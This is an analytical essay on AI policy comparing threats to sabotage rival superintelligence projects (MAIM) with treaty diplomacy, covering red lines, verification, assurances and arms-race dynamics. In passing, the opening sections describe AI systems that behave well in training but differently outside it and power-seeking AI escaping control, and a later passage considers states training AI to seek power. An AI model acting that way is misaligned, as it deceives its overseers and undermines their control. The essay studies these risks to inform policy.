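# Threats of sabotage and treaty diplomacy in AI policy: whether they can coexist

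## What sabotage deterrence and treaty diplomacy propose

Sabotage deterrence and treaty diplomacy are two ways for a government to keep another country from building dangerous artificial intelligence. In sabotage deterrence, the government discourages a rival's AI project by threatening to disable it. In treaty diplomacy, it tries to get the rival to accept limits on AI and let outsiders check its compliance. A government could attempt both by announcing that it will disable a certain kind of AI project if the rival starts one, and in the same month offering the rival an agreement. The agreement might require the rival to admit inspectors to its data centres, which hold the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI systems. The rival would then have to decide whether the offer was sincere, and whether the inspectors would check compliance or pick targets for sabotage.

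The AI at issue is mainly superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Much of the current debate about sabotage goes back to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their paper gave sabotage deterrence its best-known form, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

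### Why a state might fear a rival's superintelligence

The most obvious fear is domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes how a small lead in AI could grow into a large one, because capable AI systems help to build their successors, and how the leading country could turn that lead into new weapons, cyberattacks or influence operations. At the extreme, it would have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could get its way against any other state indefinitely. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that this is technically possible, because the leader would have to limit the damage from a nuclear-armed victim's retaliation to a level it could bear. But a government that believes its survival is at stake may act on that belief even if it is wrong.

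The rival might also lose control of what it builds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists this as one of three dangers of racing, along with war and being overtaken. Developers train AI systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, but systems with different goals can behave the same way in training and then differently outside it. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could do harm far beyond the country that made it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which forty per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

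These fears call for different remedies. The risk of domination depends on the gap between countries' AI systems. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues that China would probably keep its standing if its systems stayed nearly as good as American ones. Parity does much less to prevent loss of control, since either of two evenly matched countries could build a system it cannot control. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) warn that the United States and China might rush ahead for economic reasons even if each had credibly given up trying to dominate the other.

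Some governments simply want to stay ahead in AI. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a US congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive work. A threat made for advantage may look identical to a threat made for safety, but the threatening state's treatment of its own projects should reveal the difference. A state that considers a kind of research too dangerous for anyone should be willing to give it up, while one that wants a lead will exempt itself. Delaney expects the target to notice the difference. If China attacked American AI projects while building up its own, the United States would likely escalate. But if China were frightened enough to attack, it would likely also accept limits on its own work, which would make a joint slowdown easier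 to negotiate.

### The basic terms of deterrence

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment. Denial makes an act likely to fail. A government may decide not to start a superintelligence project if it expects rivals to disable the project before completion. Punishment threatens further losses, such as losing foreign trade as well as the project. States have tended to rely on punishment, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

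A state making either kind of threat has to give some idea of what will trigger it. A red line is the activity that a deterring state says will trigger its response, such as a rival's AI systems starting to design their successors without human researchers.

The target also needs assurance, a credible promise that it will not be attacked anyway if it complies. A government might, for instance, promise to leave a rival's declared data centres alone as long as inspectors find no violation. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, an article in international relations theory, treats such promises as half of successful coercion, because the target has to expect both punishment for defiance and restraint for compliance.

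In the AI case, the leading developer also has to make a promise. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince others that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. This is difficult partly because the promise has to hold after the United States has become much stronger, when its leaders or their aims may have changed. They think the task is very hard if everyone is certain that the United States will get overwhelming power. They find it more manageable if rivals are unsure, because a modest increase in their confidence in the promise might then be enough to keep them from attacking.

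Such an attack would be preventive, meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. Israel's 2007 air strike on a suspected reactor in Syria, which had no nuclear weapons, is an example. Researchers disagree about how likely AI is to provoke one. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out a framework of variables that raise or lower the risk. Patell and Guest place Burdette's work at the low end of existing estimates and that of Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. Rendall and colleagues fall between the two. They find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, but they think either might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the other side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

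### MAIM, step by step

Hendrycks later restated the case for MAIM with Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, in reply to critics. As Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, present it, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could field new weapons faster than anyone could answer them, and might even undo its rivals' nuclear deterrents.
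2. Rivals would not believe its promises to use that power peacefully, so they would see the project as a threat to their existence.
3. The likeliest route to such a lead is an intelligence recursion: fully autonomous AI research that designs successive generations of AI. A country only months ahead could use one to leap far beyond the rest, or could lose control of the result.
4. Security services would see it coming, because watching rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it is already their job.
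5. The largest AI projects are open to disruption. They depend on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in conspicuous facilities, and hardening them (protecting, hiding or dispersing them) would cost time that a racing state does not want to lose.
6. A state that expects rivals to disable its project therefore has reason to hold back, or to choose a less alarming way of building AI.

Patell and Guest object to the second step, which in their view ignores the possibility of building trust on purpose.

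Hendrycks and colleagues offer MAIM partly as a description of the current situation. They call it the default because the motives and means for sabotage exist whether or not anybody endorses the idea, and they deny that they are advocating attacks. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they picture the United States threatening cyberattacks to keep China from superintelligence, and they expect Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin to threaten the United States in the same way if it gets close.

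Delaney separates this prediction from the accompanying recommendation that governments should try to make the standoff more likely and more stable. As a rough estimate, Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. Given that, there is a 60 per cent chance that China would act forcefully enough to set American AI back by at least six months, and given both, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these come to about one in four. The inputs are one analyst's guesses, so the product is only a rough guide, but it shows that threats alone are less likely to slow AI down when all three steps have to happen. People who agree on these odds could still disagree about whether governments should work towards the standoff.

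The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. But under MAIM a state threatens to act before a rival's project succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme and call it preemption. Strategists usually use that word for striking an enemy who is about to strike, and disabling a research project because of the power it might later confer looks more like preventive attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that a bid for total dominance is itself close to an act of war. They add that the deterrent does not depend on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage, since a government that expects its project to fail has reason to hesitate whoever is responsible.

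The proposed responses escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, overt cyberattack, physical attack on AI facilities, and wider hostilities. Espionage comes first because a state has to know what its rival is doing before it can object. Covert sabotage delays a project while leaving both governments room to avoid a public confrontation. An overt cyberattack makes the objection plain but gives up that room. Up to this point the threat is mostly one of denial. The highest steps also threaten punishment, because the target could lose far more than its AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to escalate gradually, so that the target learns at each step that it has crossed a line and has time to negotiate before the next. If the target presses on, refuses talks and hardens its facilities, the other states will have learned something about its intentions.

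MAIM's proposers suggest the intelligence recursion as the main red line, and they distinguish it from research in which AI merely assists people. That boundary may be getting harder to draw. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that the work coding agents already do for AI developers arguably shows early stages of self-reinforcing AI progress. Hendrycks and Khoja do not think a red line has to be exact. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could draw a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with some ambiguity and reduce it through regular talks between governments.

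They concede that, left alone, all this could slide into unstructured attacks based on poor intelligence, so they propose measures to steady it. States would make known how they would escalate their responses, tie threats to concrete national security interests, discuss red lines with several governments at once, and avoid hardening AI projects in ways that look like preparation for a breakout. States would also agree on ways to verify that commitments are kept, including checks on where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Delaney also proposes putting data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Barnett and Scher point out that security has to be strong enough to keep AI systems from terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival governments to see in and, if necessary, interfere.

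*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* questions whether the threats are credible, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions whether states can observe one another well enough. The stabilising measures matter for diplomacy because they already involve considerable cooperation. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a minimal MAIM needs no new treaty, while more stable versions include verification and enforcement. A government that followed all of their advice would often be negotiating with its rival.

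### Limits, verification and enforcement

Under the treaty approach, states agree on limits first and use force, if at all, only against violators. Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an eventual worldwide halt, describe a version in two stages. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work. They could later use it for a "Halt", a moratorium on the most advanced AI until researchers have good grounds for thinking it safe to resume, which might take decades. A government that sees no need for a halt could still want the switch, since its monitoring would also help against terrorism and international instability.

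Published drafts differ on whether the limits would apply to how much computing power a project uses, what its AI systems can do, or how many data centres and chip factories a country keeps. To verify the limits, governments would mainly watch the chips. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and its capabilities are difficult to measure, but the most advanced systems have needed thousands of specialised chips, which are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship and house. Arms control offers some models for verification. Under the Treaty on Open Skies, for instance, countries flew reconnaissance missions over one another's territory.

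How good the verification has to be depends on breakout time, the time a country would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Barnett and Scher's condition amounts to this:

detection time + response time < breakout time

Sabotage threats require countries to detect a rival's breakout before it succeeds, and a treaty has to meet the same condition. Better monitoring speeds up detection. Dismantling data centres slows breakout, much as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had countries scrap existing warships. Barnett and Scher observe that with both changes, a regime of mutual sabotage threats starts to resemble their Off Switch proposal.

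The two approaches are most similar in enforcement. Signatories might respond to a violation with trade restrictions, or they might eventually disable the offending project, in which case the treaty would depend on the same threat as MAIM. Barnett and Scher nonetheless rate the risks of war and loss of control as low under a halt, while under threats of sabotage they rate the risk of war as high and the risk of loss of control as medium. These ratings come from people who prefer the halt, though they admit that it would be difficult to implement and would delay AI's benefits.

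### Three ways threats and treaties could relate

Before MAIM was proposed, a forum essay described the choice between these approaches as the "rival AI deployment problem". It imagines a government with convincing evidence that a rival is more than 75 per cent likely to be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. The government can acquiesce, which avoids a fight but lets the rival alone decide how much safety is enough. It can seek an agreement before deployment, if each side can find a way to trust the other to comply. Or it can threaten coercion, from sanctions through clandestine operations to military strikes, which requires no one's consent but may escalate out of control. The essay judged agreement the least bad option, but suggested that very careful threats might bring a reluctant state back to negotiations, so a government could combine the two.

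Threats and treaties could be substitutes. A government has less reason to accept inspectors at home if it is confident that it can disable any dangerous project abroad, and less reason to prepare for sabotage if it trusts a working treaty. Barnett and Scher describe such a case in their sabotage scenario, where AI progress stalls without any international cooperation because every country fears interference.

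Sabotage deterrence and treaty diplomacy could support each other. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals are unlikely to agree to stop AI development without some way to detect and defeat cheating, and that governments will not hurry to build verification systems until deterrence gives them a reason to. On this view, deterrence comes first and leads to a treaty. Barnett and Scher are much less confident in the threat, but they also think the visibility into rivals' AI development needed for deterrence could lay the groundwork for verifying an agreement.

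The two approaches could also interfere with each other. To make its threat of sabotage believable, a government has to show that it can reach its rival's AI projects and is willing to disable them. This makes it harder for the rival to believe that complying with a treaty will keep those projects safe, especially if it has to tell inspectors where they are. The rival then has reason to disperse its chips and leave some undeclared, which would make them much harder for inspectors to count.

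## Do threats of sabotage help or block agreements? The strategic arguments

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break any AI treaty that has no threat of force behind it. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that threats can push a reluctant government into talks and give it a reason to accept inspections.

One can accept the point about enforcement and reject the rest. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, opens with that proposal. Under it, the agreement comes first and only violators face the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja want the threat to come first and help produce the agreement, a much more demanding role than enforcement.

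Threats of sabotage don't necessarily push a government towards a treaty. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), lists three ways a country can avert attacks on its AI projects. It can protect them, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals and make peace more attractive to them. Only reassurance leads towards a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja count on the cost of protecting projects, and the suspicion it arouses, to discourage governments from doing so, but a government that expects to win the race might still protect its projects.

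Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, objected that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja agree about the danger but blame it on the race itself. They argue that even without organised threats, poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack, and a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. If so, a government that renounced threats would still have to negotiate with frightened rivals, and with fewer rules about what might provoke them. This reply depends on the prediction that governments would attack by default.

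### Prediction and recommendation

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney complained that the original MAIM paper left it unclear whether a standoff was a forecast or a recommendation. They examined only the forecast, and doubted it. Governments currently regard training an AI system as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous, and those attitudes would have to change a great deal for MAIM to work. A reader who defended the MAIM paper in the comments conceded that it could have been clearer. This reader took the forecast to be that large AI projects are open to disruption and that rivals have reason to disrupt them, and the recommendation to be that states should keep it that way as technology changes, for instance by agreeing to concentrate their chips in a few places even when they no longer need to.

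Delaney later separated the two into "descriptive MAIM" and "normative MAIM". The one-in-four estimate given earlier applies to descriptive MAIM. Whether the standoff would last for years is a separate question, and Delaney thinks the answer depends crucially on verification, because a government that cannot tell whether its rival is complying will want to defect first.

Delaney puts no probability on the normative version, because it depends partly on values. The essay compares a world in which MAIM escalates to nuclear war, one in which it leads to a negotiated slowdown, and one in which China does nothing and the United States reaches superintelligence alone. People will rank these differently depending on how bad they think a nuclear war would be, how likely they think researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much they mind sharing the future with China.

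For diplomacy, the most important question is whether rivals will threaten sabotage anyway. If they will, a government cannot keep threats out of the talks by declining to make any. If they won't, a government that adopts MAIM adds a new danger to talks that might have gone ahead without it. Delaney's first two estimates multiply to 42 per cent, which makes forceful Chinese sabotage slightly less likely than not, but that figure is too rough and too close to even to settle the question for a government deciding today.

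Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should leave AI projects somewhat below the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can observe them and do not feel driven to physical attack. People who prefer the race should instead protect data centres in advance and threaten severe retaliation. A government cannot do both, but it can fund verification research under either policy, and Delaney recommends this to both camps.

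### Seven conditions for successful deterrence

Abecassis accepts that states will not let a rival build superintelligence unopposed, but doubts that MAIM would stop states from building it. The essay uses earlier deterrence research to set out seven conditions and assesses MAIM against each.

| Condition | How MAIM does, in Abecassis's analysis |
|---|---|
| The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | Doubtful: AI research becomes automated by degrees, so a rival can advance in small steps |
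| The threatening state can monitor the red line | Not met: even developers struggle to predict what a new system will be able to do |
| The threatening state can communicate the red line clearly | Not met: the original paper offers examples but no precise definition |
| The rival believes that the threatening state can carry out the threat | Doubtful: sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it |
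| The rival believes that the threatening state is willing to carry it out | Doubtful for open attacks, though gradual escalation may demonstrate resolve |
| The threatened cost exceeds what the rival hopes to gain | Doubtful: a delay is a small price for a chance at world dominance |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Partly met: leaders often avoid risk, but fear or ambition could make them reckless |

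MAIM clearly meets none of these conditions, though it comes closest on the last. Even there, Abecassis notes that private companies do most AI development, so a government might let them continue for fear that it would lose the race if it interfered.

The main problem with red lines is timing. An intelligence recursion comes so late that rivals might have only days or weeks to respond, though Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence. Drawing the line earlier, at systems that could run a recursion, raises another problem. AI systems tend to improve across the board, so a company that sets out to build a better programmer will probably also build a better AI researcher. Engineers can also extend a system's abilities after training in ways they did not foresee, and a foreign government relying on spies would know less than the engineers do.

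Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. This would delay some of AI's benefits, but outsiders could monitor compliance. Several treaty proposals set their limits near the same point, so an agreement could supply what MAIM lacks, a written limit that inspectors can check by counting hardware. Hendrycks and Khoja partly concede this, saying that better transparency would let states commit to earlier red lines with wider safety margins. The objections about red lines are therefore much weaker against a threat that enforces an agreement than against a threat made without one, where they remain strong.

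Sabotage may also do too little damage to deter a rival. Abecassis cites Stuxnet, the cyber operation against Iran's nuclear programme, which probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr of RAND, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. If sabotage can only delay, a state that expects superintelligence to bring it permanent security may accept the delay. Its rival would then have to threaten wider punishment, which Abecassis considers far more likely to escalate out of control.

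Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can be useful without stopping a project. If other states object most strongly to a recursion, a racing government has some reason to choose a safer method. Spending on protection also leaves it less to spend on research. This modest defence gives up the idea of a standoff in which no state dares to try. But delay is more useful under a treaty, because sabotage that delays a violator by six months gives the other parties six more months to respond.

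### Whether a vague red line can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. They cite American hints of a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack, and legal terms like "reasonable" that constrain people without being defined. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody has said exactly what a Russian jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia would probably behave more aggressively if it knew that nothing would happen.

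These examples show that vague threats can work, but AI capability grows in small steps, whereas bringing down a national power grid is a single event that everyone would recognise. A government could take each step while pointing out that it hardly differed from the last, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. The NATO example is closer to the AI case because incursions vary in degree, and there Russia holds back somewhat but keeps testing the limits. Testing the limits would be more dangerous with AI if the last few steps went quickly.

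The cyberattack example also weakens the case for MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American policy, as stated in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, to argue that China might not dare to sabotage American AI. If a vague nuclear threat deters attacks on the power grid, it may also deter attacks on data centres. China's threat to sabotage them would then be less likely to deter the United States.

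A threat can be vague about the response or about what triggers it. Abecassis describes the American policy of "strategic ambiguity" on Taiwan, under which the United States leaves its reaction uncertain but everybody understands that the trigger is a large-scale Chinese attack. An AI agreement could similarly set an exact limit on, say, computing power and leave the consequences of a violation partly uncertain. It could not easily leave the limit itself vague, because inspectors cannot certify that a country has respected a limit that nobody has defined.

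Hendrycks and Khoja might accept this, since they reject empty thresholds such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans at most tasks) and want talks to reduce the ambiguity over time. Until then, they rely on gradual escalation to show a rival where the line is. But the rival could just as well read small early acts of sabotage as the start of a larger attack.

### The charge of circularity

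Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections, so it need not rely on spies alone when deciding whether sabotage is justified. Abecassis finds this circular because the threat requires a red line that the state can monitor, and monitoring it requires the inspections that the threat was supposed to win.

Abecassis sees one solution, which is for a state to threaten targets whose importance it can judge without inspections, such as harmless AI projects or targets unconnected with AI. But this is close to blackmail, which governments have good reason to resist, and the threatening state would have to examine any openness it extracted this way with great suspicion.

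A gentler solution is possible if openness comes in degrees. A government may learn from satellites and spies that its rival is building an enormous data centre, but not what the rival will do there. It can then threaten only the largest and most obvious projects, and offer to drop the threat in return for an inspection. The inspection's findings would help it make a more exact threat, and perhaps a more exact agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja describe a similar sequence, in which deterrence starts with each state's own capabilities and matures into international verification. The sequence can start only if spies can see enough of the right things, and AI Frontiers has published reasons to doubt that they can.

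Even if it does start, the threatening state has to make its first threats when it knows least. It could treat a refusal to admit inspectors as the violation, since a refusal is easier to see than a rival's research, but a government with nothing dangerous to hide might also refuse. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that the civilian and military uses of AI are so entangled that verifying limits on it would require intrusive access to both military and economic secrets. A state that attacked everyone who guarded such secrets would attack some innocent projects. The circularity charge is therefore a reason to ask for little at first and to keep the penalty for refusing well short of sabotage, though it does not rule out getting from threats to inspections.

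### Why a threat also needs a promise

A state's threat to sabotage its rival can fail even if the state has the means to carry it out, a clear red line and good intelligence. Thomas Schelling, the economist whose Cold War writing shaped modern deterrence theory, argued that coercion differs from brute force because it leaves the victim a choice. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, he writes that coercive violence has to be "avoidable by accommodation". A government that expects sabotage of its data centres whatever it does has no reason to give up what is inside them.

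Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, thinks that scholars and officials have paid too little attention to assurances. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) cites studies in which American threats worked between 18 and 31 per cent of the time, depending on how researchers count. It also finds about thirteen times as many threats as assurances in American National Security Strategy documents since 1987. Pauly's explanation is the "assurance dilemma", in which steps that make a threat more believable tend to make the promise of restraint less believable. Moving troops to a border, for instance, shows resolve but can also be the start of an invasion. Preparing to disable a rival's data centres can likewise show resolve while also being the first step of an attack.

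The book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, applies this to the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941. When Japan's ambassador offered significant concessions in late August, Franklin Roosevelt added two conditions. In November, when Japan was ready to comply, he made ten more demands. Japanese leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and went to war. Pauly admits that no theory of coercion fully explains that decision, because the government was so fanatical. The mechanism is clearer in a smaller case from 2017, when hackers linked to North Korea locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded a few hundred dollars from each victim. They gave little sign that paying would bring the files back, and after a week only about 300 victims had paid.

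Even a sincere government can find it hard to promise restraint if it has several grievances, because the target may expect to be punished for the others after settling one. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and the two countries are at odds over Taiwan. If China admitted inspectors and none of the pressure eased, it would gain little by complying. Pauly recommends attaching each demand to its own punishment, so that meeting the demand ends the punishment. In the AI case, the threat of sabotage would apply only to specified AI work and would lapse when that work stopped.

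A government that threatens sabotage may also be unable to promise that other countries won't attack. Delaney points out that Russia might have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia has no other way to compete. The United States could accept limits to satisfy China and still suffer a Russian attack. Pauly calls such third parties spoilers and suggests winning them over, compensating them or shutting them out. China could not be sure of doing any of these with Russia.

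Secrecy makes this problem worse. Untraceable sabotage may still deter, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, but a promise to stop reassures the other side only if it can tell whether the promise has been kept. If a data centre fails a month after the agreement, its owners have to work out whether their treaty partner cheated, a third country attacked or the equipment broke. States that are better at deniable sabotage will therefore find it harder to prove that they have stopped.

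Compliance can also be dangerous because a government that opens its facilities may show its rival more than the rival knew to ask about, and so invite new demands or an attack. Pauly proposes that the threatening state tell the target how much it already knows. This could work fairly well for large data centres, which foreign intelligence services can probably find anyway. It would help much less with secret research methods or undeclared sites, where compliance would reveal something new.

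All of this is easier when a state wants to keep its rival from starting something than when it wants the rival to stop or change course, which political scientists call compellence. In deterrence, the threatening state can simply continue to do nothing, but in compellence it may already be inflicting harm and has to promise to stop. Pauly warns in the policy brief *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* that compellence can even undermine deterrence. A threat to disable any future recursion is deterrence, but a threat meant to make a rival open its data centres or sign a treaty is compellence. Hendrycks and Khoja's hope of pressing reluctant states into agreements therefore relies on compellence, while keeping states in an agreement they have already joined relies on deterrence, which is easier.

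Abecassis recommends looking into offering a share of AI's benefits as an inducement, alongside credible assurances. Pauly would distinguish between the two, because a reward does little for a government that expects to be attacked after accepting it. Assurances do not have to be perfect, though. Any government that gives in to a threat risks having it carried out anyway, and it may accept a high risk to avoid something worse.

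The bet looks much worse if complying lets the other side pull far ahead. Delaney shares Patell and Guest's worry that an American promise made before superintelligence might not hold afterwards. One possible remedy is a rule that American AI systems must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. Delaney suspects that the United States would not want to constrain itself that much. Similar limits on both countries would reduce the problem, since neither would have to rely on the goodwill of a vastly stronger partner.

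### Doing without the threat

Mazarr would drop the threat of sabotage because he believes it encourages secrecy and arms racing and is unnecessary. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and through many small steps, so no government would face a moment when it had to strike or be dominated. Instead, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Each would also keep up in AI, watch the other closely and make its society and its AI facilities harder to harm. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also replace threats with resilience.

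Mazarr allows that one sharp threshold on the way to superintelligence could change this. A bare promise would then be hardest to keep just when both sides most needed it to hold. The plan would also make verification harder in one respect, because it includes hiding and dispersing AI facilities that inspectors would have to find.

A government could not both make Mazarr's promise and adopt MAIM. It could make a narrower promise to leave alone any country that keeps to agreed limits, and reserve sabotage for one that breaks them. Pauly thinks coercion needs this kind of assurance. The doubts about red lines, intelligence and capability mainly affect how a government should carry out this policy. It should use early limits that inspectors can check, and should not count on sabotage to do more than cause delay.

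The assurance problem can make threats of sabotage incompatible with a treaty. If a government continues covert sabotage as a routine part of competition, or uses the threat to hold its rival back while exempting itself, the rival gains no safety by complying and has no reason to sign. The same is true if the government intends to stop but cannot convince the rival that it has. Better inspections of the rival's data centres would not help, because the doubt is about the conduct of the state that made the threat.

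## Can deterrence signals start an arms race? The strategic arguments

A government that doubts it will be left alone if it complies with a threat has to protect itself in some other way. It might hide its data centres, speed up its research or prepare to strike back. The country that made the threat may see these steps as signs of the danger it feared and add to its own preparations. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe.

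Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gives the standard account of when the dilemma is severe. Its severity depends mainly on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether other states can tell a defensive build-up from an offensive one. In the worst case, attack is easier and the two kinds of build-up look alike, so even a peaceful state has reason to arm heavily. In the best case, defence is easier and a defensive build-up is recognisable, so a state can make itself safe without alarming others.

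Sabotage of AI projects seems close to the worst case. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that an attacker can choose among many weak points in a country's AI industry, and that some kinds of attack would cost very little. Preparations are also hard to interpret. A foreign intelligence service that can watch a company's research from the inside may also be able to disrupt it, and the company cannot tell which the service intends to do.

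Jervis also expected cooperation to be more likely when states gain little by cheating and lose little when a partner cheats. Anyone who thinks superintelligence would bring lasting dominance expects both the gain and the loss to be large.

### When threats restrain and when they provoke

In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two explanations of how wars begin, which course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call the deterrence model and the spiral model. In both, a government adopts a policy that it wrongly expects to make its rival comply. In the deterrence model the policy is too soft, and concessions persuade an aggressor that nobody will stop it. The spiral model describes a policy that is too harsh. The two sides have less to fight about than they think, but each mistakes the other's precautions for hostility, and threats confirm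 that impression. The usual examples are the 1930s for the deterrence model and 1914 for the spiral model.

Arms spirals are hard to stop partly because governments judge themselves and their rivals differently. A state may see a rival's arms purchases as proof of aggression without applying the same reasoning to its own, according to the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a set of study notes on strategy.

The effect of a sabotage threat depends on why the rival is building advanced AI. A government that hopes to dominate the world may give up if it expects to fail, but one that mainly fears domination by others will see the threat as another reason to hurry. Hendrycks and Khoja usually have the first kind of rival in mind. The two can look the same from outside, though, and one government may have officials of both kinds.

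### Four routes to an arms race

Threats of sabotage could lead governments to build up the means to attack AI projects. A government that is behind in AI might accept the loss of its own projects if it could destroy the leader's, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen. To deter that government, the leader has to threaten something worse than sabotaging its projects in return. Mueller warns that the military power needed for such threats can create a security dilemma, and that open attacks on a rival's military AI could convince the rival that war is coming. Mazarr also sees a gap in both countries' ability to hit each other's AI sites without nuclear weapons, which a government that adopted MAIM might try to close.

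Some of the new weapons might be AI systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider whether states under a deterrence regime would train AI to police and resist their rivals, and so encourage it to seek power. They are unsure how much this would add to AI's tendency to seek power, because states would train AI to favour their own interests anyway.

The build-up could also be fairly modest. The United States already pays for a military designed to fight China, and Mueller thinks relying on threats of punishment may be cheaper than protecting every AI facility. Any new spending would probably go largely to covert and cyber units, which are hard for a rival to count.

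The threatened government could instead conceal its facilities, defend them, or build spare ones so that losing a few would not stop the work. Its rival would then need better spies and better means of attack to keep its threat credible, and each improvement would justify further protection. Better security would also make theft harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of cybersecurity on which AI companies reached about level two or three in 2025, while keeping out the best-funded foreign services takes level five. Sabotage becomes more attractive to a rival that can no longer steal the leader's models, because theft gave it some hope of staying close without violence.

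A government might also sprint to build superintelligence before its rival can strike. MAIM gives it a kind of deadline, since the threat of sabotage matters only until somebody succeeds. Wildeford and Delaney expect China to be inclined to race while also threatening sabotage. A state that says it would attack to prevent superintelligence also signals to its rivals that superintelligence would be decisive, and therefore worth pursuing. Mueller advises a leading country with an insecure rival to avoid overselling the military potential of advanced AI, but this would be difficult for a government that had based its deterrent on claims about that potential.

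Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that racing could be a self-fulfilling prophecy, and illustrate this with made-up payoffs, of which only the order matters. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2, and holding back while the other races 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower mutual racing to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, lower racing alone to 3 because the winner may not gain dominance, and raise mutual restraint to 5 because deterrence and cooperation would make it safer. With these changes, a state does better by racing only if its rival races, so a signal that makes the rival expect a race can start one.

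China might not respond with a sprint. Mueller suggests that it might prefer to be a fast follower, letting American companies make the expensive discoveries and then putting them to better use. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr cites reports that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and care as much about applying AI as about having the best models. But a credible threat of sabotage could change this view by suggesting that the United States expects a decisive moment.

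Finally, the rival could read a threat made for safety as an attempt to keep it weak. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a racing state as one that wants to speed up its own AI and slow down everyone else's, and a sabotage threat would help it slow the others down. The original MAIM proposal does little to dispel this suspicion, because it is part of a strategy that would also keep advanced chips from spreading and stop rivals from reaching superintelligence first. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the whole strategy was meant to preserve an American lead.

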